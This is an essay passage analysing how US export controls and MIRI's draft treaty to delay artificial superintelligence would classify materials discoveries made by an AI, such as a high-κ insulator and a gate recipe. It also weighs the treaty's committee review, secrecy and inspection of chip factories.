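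The test for required technology may be the most useful one for a materials AI, because it depends on a comparison that a simulation can sometimes make. A program could calculate the gate's equivalent thickness with the old and new insulators, and flag the new one if only its result passed the limit. This would let through the many oxide films that don't improve on what chip makers already have, which a rule based only on κ might block. However, the program would need an up-to-date baseline, and chip makers keep their best results secret. It would also flag an excellent insulator that capacitor designers needed.

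Other parts of the law can't be built into a program. A scientist who intends to publish can later decide not to. A company that is unsure about a rule can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion. The system also relies on punishment. A person who deliberately breaks these rules can face up to 20 years in prison, whereas a developer can do little more than close a dishonest user's account.

### The four test results in law

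These rules do not flag the solid battery electrolyte, because neither the 2022 materials rule nor the gate-all-around rule covers it, and a battery manufacturer is not a chip factory. A keyword filter or a limit on κ could flag it by mistake.

The high-κ insulator also falls outside both rules, because neither sets a limit on the dielectric constant. Chip makers anywhere can use the material if a university publishes it. If a company keeps it secret, the control on recipients can block a sale to an advanced chip factory in China while still allowing one to a capacitor maker.

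The treatment for silicon surfaces gets similar results for a slightly different reason. Solar manufacturers also use the chemistry, so it is not used only to make gate-all-around transistors. A version tuned for stacked silicon sheets could be used only for those transistors, and the solar industry would lose almost nothing if officials restricted it.

Export law works best on the tuned gate recipe if the recipe is for a gate-all-around transistor and its owner keeps it secret. It then counts as a process recipe, and its owner normally can't send it to China. A general explanation of scavenging would remain open because scientists have already published it. But if an American chip maker's own AI writes the recipe for its American engineers, they can use it to make better AI chips without applying for a licence.

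## A proposed treaty that restricts chip research and permits materials AI

Export law leaves an American chip maker free to use a better gate recipe at home. A treaty could restrict the research itself in every country that signs it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. One of its articles restricts research towards better AI chips and encourages AI for materials science.

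*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation anyone may use to train an AI, track AI chips and restrict some kinds of research. The goal is to delay artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

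### What Article VIII restricts and permits

Article VIII opens by restricting "only" research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It then lists four kinds of restricted research:

- much better methods of training general-purpose AI
- methods of training AI outside monitored facilities, for example across many scattered computers
- "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components"
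- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The next paragraph permits and encourages AI research for specific applications, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include materials science, drug discovery and climate modelling.

An international body called the Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would label all restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Scientists could continue Controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent Banned research, and they could not fund, teach or publish it, or help anyone else do it. Under the article, the division decides which label applies, although the drafters' notes describe work on better AI chip designs as banned.

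The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change them. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could move a boundary at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Permission to build the system

A developer could build a simple property predictor under this treaty, because a model that estimates dielectric constants has no general cognitive capabilities to advance. Training it would also probably stay below the treaty's limits on computation. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit.

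A language model that runs a laboratory is a harder case, because training a new one might exceed the upper limit. Developers could keep using an existing model or request an exemption, which the treaty allows for uses its officials consider safe. The treaty would also require monitoring of every supercomputer, including those that run FORUM-AI's simulations.

The treaty still leaves unclear how it would treat the system's discovery of the solar engineers' film. It permits materials AI that doesn't become more general, and finding an oxide doesn't make the system more general. But the treaty also restricts research that improves chips, and the film might improve them.

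A lawyer for the solar engineers could point to the word "only" and argue that one film, which chip makers would need years to adopt, does not materially advance towards superintelligence. But if the division judged every result separately, it might never find one important enough to restrict, even if a hundred of them together made chips much better. An opposing lawyer could point out that the list includes any advance in making AI-relevant chips, however small.

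Good intentions wouldn't exempt the solar engineers either. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. Since a discovery can meet those conditions by accident, they must depend on what a result does rather than on what the researchers intended. Article IX applies to chip research too, though the drafters may have been thinking mainly of algorithms.

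The draft's definitions do not help much. It defines an AI chip as a circuit designed primarily for AI computations, but it does not define "AI-relevant chips" or "chip components". A component could be as large as the memory stack beside an AI processor or as small as the oxide in one transistor.

### The version published with the book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft treaty published with their book contains the same two clauses on chips, but the rest of *Article VIII* is stricter. It restricts research that meets "any of the conditions" on its list, so the solar engineers could not argue that their film was too minor to count. It also has no exemption for materials science or any other application. The book's version restricts all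 research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, while the November draft restricts such research only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The book's *Article II* leaves the same terms undefined, so officials would still have to decide whether an oxide is a chip component. Its *Article IX* would let inspectors monitor some researchers' whereabouts and employment, while the November draft mentions only employment.

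MIRI's *Summary*, an informal May 2026 account of the November draft, uses a third wording for the restricted area: "fabrication methods of AI chips or components". A new insulator is a material and not a method, so this wording would probably restrict only the recipe for depositing it in a transistor and leave the insulator itself unrestricted. The drafters may not have intended any difference, but small changes in wording like this determine whether capacitor designers can use the result.

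### Why the drafters include hardware

The treaty depends on finding and monitoring AI chips. This is feasible because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them on machines that only ASML sells. A simpler way of making chips could let someone produce AI chips without inspectors knowing, which might be worse for the treaty than a faster chip from a factory already under inspection.

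The drafters' other reason is electricity. A secret data centre is easier to find if it uses a lot of power:

power = operations per second / operations per joule

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about one with the capacity of 1,000. If new chips performed ten times as many operations per joule, a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would use as much power as 1,000 H100s use now.

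This second reason applies to materials as well as recipes. Gate leakage fell more than tenfold when Intel adopted its hafnium insulator, and a better insulator could save more power. So an official who followed the drafters' reasoning would have grounds to restrict the insulator, even though the article's wording leaves its status unclear.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they hope their restrictions can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". Most of their argument is about algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year, so ordinary computers would eventually be enough. For algorithms, their hope is reasonable, because a ban on better ways of training general-purpose AI would have very little effect on a battery chemist's work.

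The hope is harder to defend for chips. The drafters expect monitoring chip factories to have few side effects, because inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large memory and specialised circuits for multiplication. An oxide film has no such distinguishing features. The notes to Article VIII do not discuss the materials that chips share with solar cells and capacitors.

### The four test results under the November draft

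| Test result | What the wording settles | What the division would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Insulator with a high dielectric constant | Very little | Whether a new material is an advance in making chip components |
| Treatment for a silicon surface | Solar cells are not AI chips | Whether a side benefit to transistors matters |
| Solid battery electrolyte | Permitted | Nothing, unless electrochemical memory succeeds |
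| Tuned gate recipe | Restricted, if the chips are AI-relevant | Controlled or Banned |

The gate recipe is the clearest case. The treaty goes further than export law here, because an American chip maker could not freely use a Banned recipe even in the United States. But factories use some of the same processes to make phone processors and AI chips. If the division banned the recipe, phones would also improve more slowly, and this harm outside AI would be in addition to any effect on solar cells.

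The division could leave the general chemistry of the surface treatment open for solar companies to use and restrict only a version tuned for the stacked silicon sheets of an advanced transistor. This would be difficult to do with a filter.

The insulator research has no comparable split into a solar part and a chip part, and neither Controlled nor Banned suits it. If the division labelled it Controlled, the capacitor designers could continue their work and, unless the division added further rules, publish it, and chip makers would then read the paper. If the division labelled it Banned, nobody could publish or teach it, and the capacitor designers would lose it. The division might create a category in between, such as a licence for capacitor companies, but the draft doesn't provide one.

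### Objections to leaving the boundary to a committee

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader asked whether the article amounted to having a committee decide what counts as research towards general AI and then ban it. The reader supported the attempt and had no better plan, but worried that the committee would face pressure to relax its rules and, if it gave in, could easily pretend that it had drawn a good boundary.

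The same reader suggested some tests that might make the boundary firmer. Officials could require developers to name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, or to show that their system stops working without knowledge of its own field. Or they could ban any system that other researchers could successfully copy into another field.

These tests would help show whether an AI is general, but they would not prevent it from advancing chip research. A model that predicts the properties of oxides could pass every test because it has a specific task, depends on knowledge of chemistry, and would be useless for self-driving cars. The same model could still find an excellent gate insulator.

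One of the drafters replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on them. A related paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), covers how governments could check compliance but leaves open which research they should restrict. It lists AI chip design only as something the restrictions would "potentially" cover, which is more tentative than the November draft.

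### Whether review avoids the faults of a filter

Human reviewers have advantages over a fixed filter. They can ask a laboratory what it is working on, consult experts and adjust their judgments when chip designs change. They would be less likely than a keyword filter to mistake a battery paper for chip research. But they face the same difficulty as any classifier when two industries need the same result, and they usually see a result only after somebody has found it.

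Suppose a solar laboratory reports the film and the division bans it. The laboratory can lock away its notes, but its materials AI can find the film again for the next person who makes a similar request. To contain the discovery, every developer whose system could find the film would have to block that answer. The committee's decision would then depend on output filters, which already have known weaknesses.

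A laboratory could instead submit its plans beforehand. Scher includes this among 28 possible ways of checking compliance, but concedes that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. It would be especially difficult with a system that tests hundreds of materials a day and plans each round from the results of the last.

### Delay

Article VIII sets no deadline for a ruling. Even a small shortage of reviewers could cause long delays, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that laboratories submit 1,000 results a week and the division can review 800. After a year, 52 × 200 = 10,400 results are waiting, and a new one has to wait

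10,400 / 800 = 13 weeks

A solar engineer could put up with a three-month delay before publication. But if the AI couldn't use a result until the division had approved it, the same delay would stop an automated laboratory from planning its next round of experiments.

Scher notes that existing reviews of medical research are much slower than automated ones could be, and suggests using classifiers to speed up checks before publication. In the example, a classifier that cleared 700 obviously harmless results a week would leave only 300 for the reviewers, and the queue would disappear. The reviewers could correct false alarms, but they would not see the results that the classifier wrongly cleared, so the number of misses would still depend mostly on the classifier's quality.

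### Secrecy

To judge whether a film is an advance, the division would have to know what chip makers can already do, which they guard closely. Each member country has a representative in the division, so a company that submitted its best work might be showing it to officials from a rival country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

Rulings can also reveal secrets. If the division bans an oxide, anyone who hears about the ban learns that the oxide is promising. If it keeps its rulings secret, researchers can't use them to learn what is allowed.

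The drafters cite American precedents for this kind of secrecy, including Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. A closer comparison for materials science is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use an invention that affects national security. Officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. An order on a useful class of oxides would affect several industries, rather than the few people affected by an order on one patent.

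Some of the burden would fall on researchers who had found nothing restricted. Under Article IX, officials could interview scientists in "adjacent areas", monitor their employment and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A university group that grows oxide films on silicon could easily fall under these measures. The drafters suggest monitoring chip companies instead of individual chip engineers because it would be cheaper, but this would miss a result from a solar laboratory.

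Penalties might also frighten people away from permitted work. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the threat of prison deterred AI researchers that strongly, some materials scientists would probably avoid oxide films until the division had made its boundary clear. Scher also warns that well-meaning officials could harm unrestricted research by applying the rules badly.

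### Checking the chips instead of the research

Some of Scher's proposals for chips would not require anyone to judge a material. Companies that sell chip-design software could limit its use to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. Inspectors could examine new designs, or take finished chips apart, to check that performance was not improving in ways the treaty restricts.

Enforcing the restrictions at chip factories would suit results that several industries share. Solar engineers could publish their work on a solar-cell film, and capacitor designers could use the insulator. Inspectors would step in only if a factory made a better AI chip, and they would not need to know which discovery had improved it. They also would not have to examine thousands of laboratories, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips.

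A materials AI developer could not set up such inspections alone, and the inspections would miss a secret factory. They also would not stop knowledge from building up while the treaty was in force. According to MIRI, a country could withdraw after 12 months' notice. During that time the coalition could try to remove the country's capacity to build superintelligence, but it could not take back years of published research on better chip materials.
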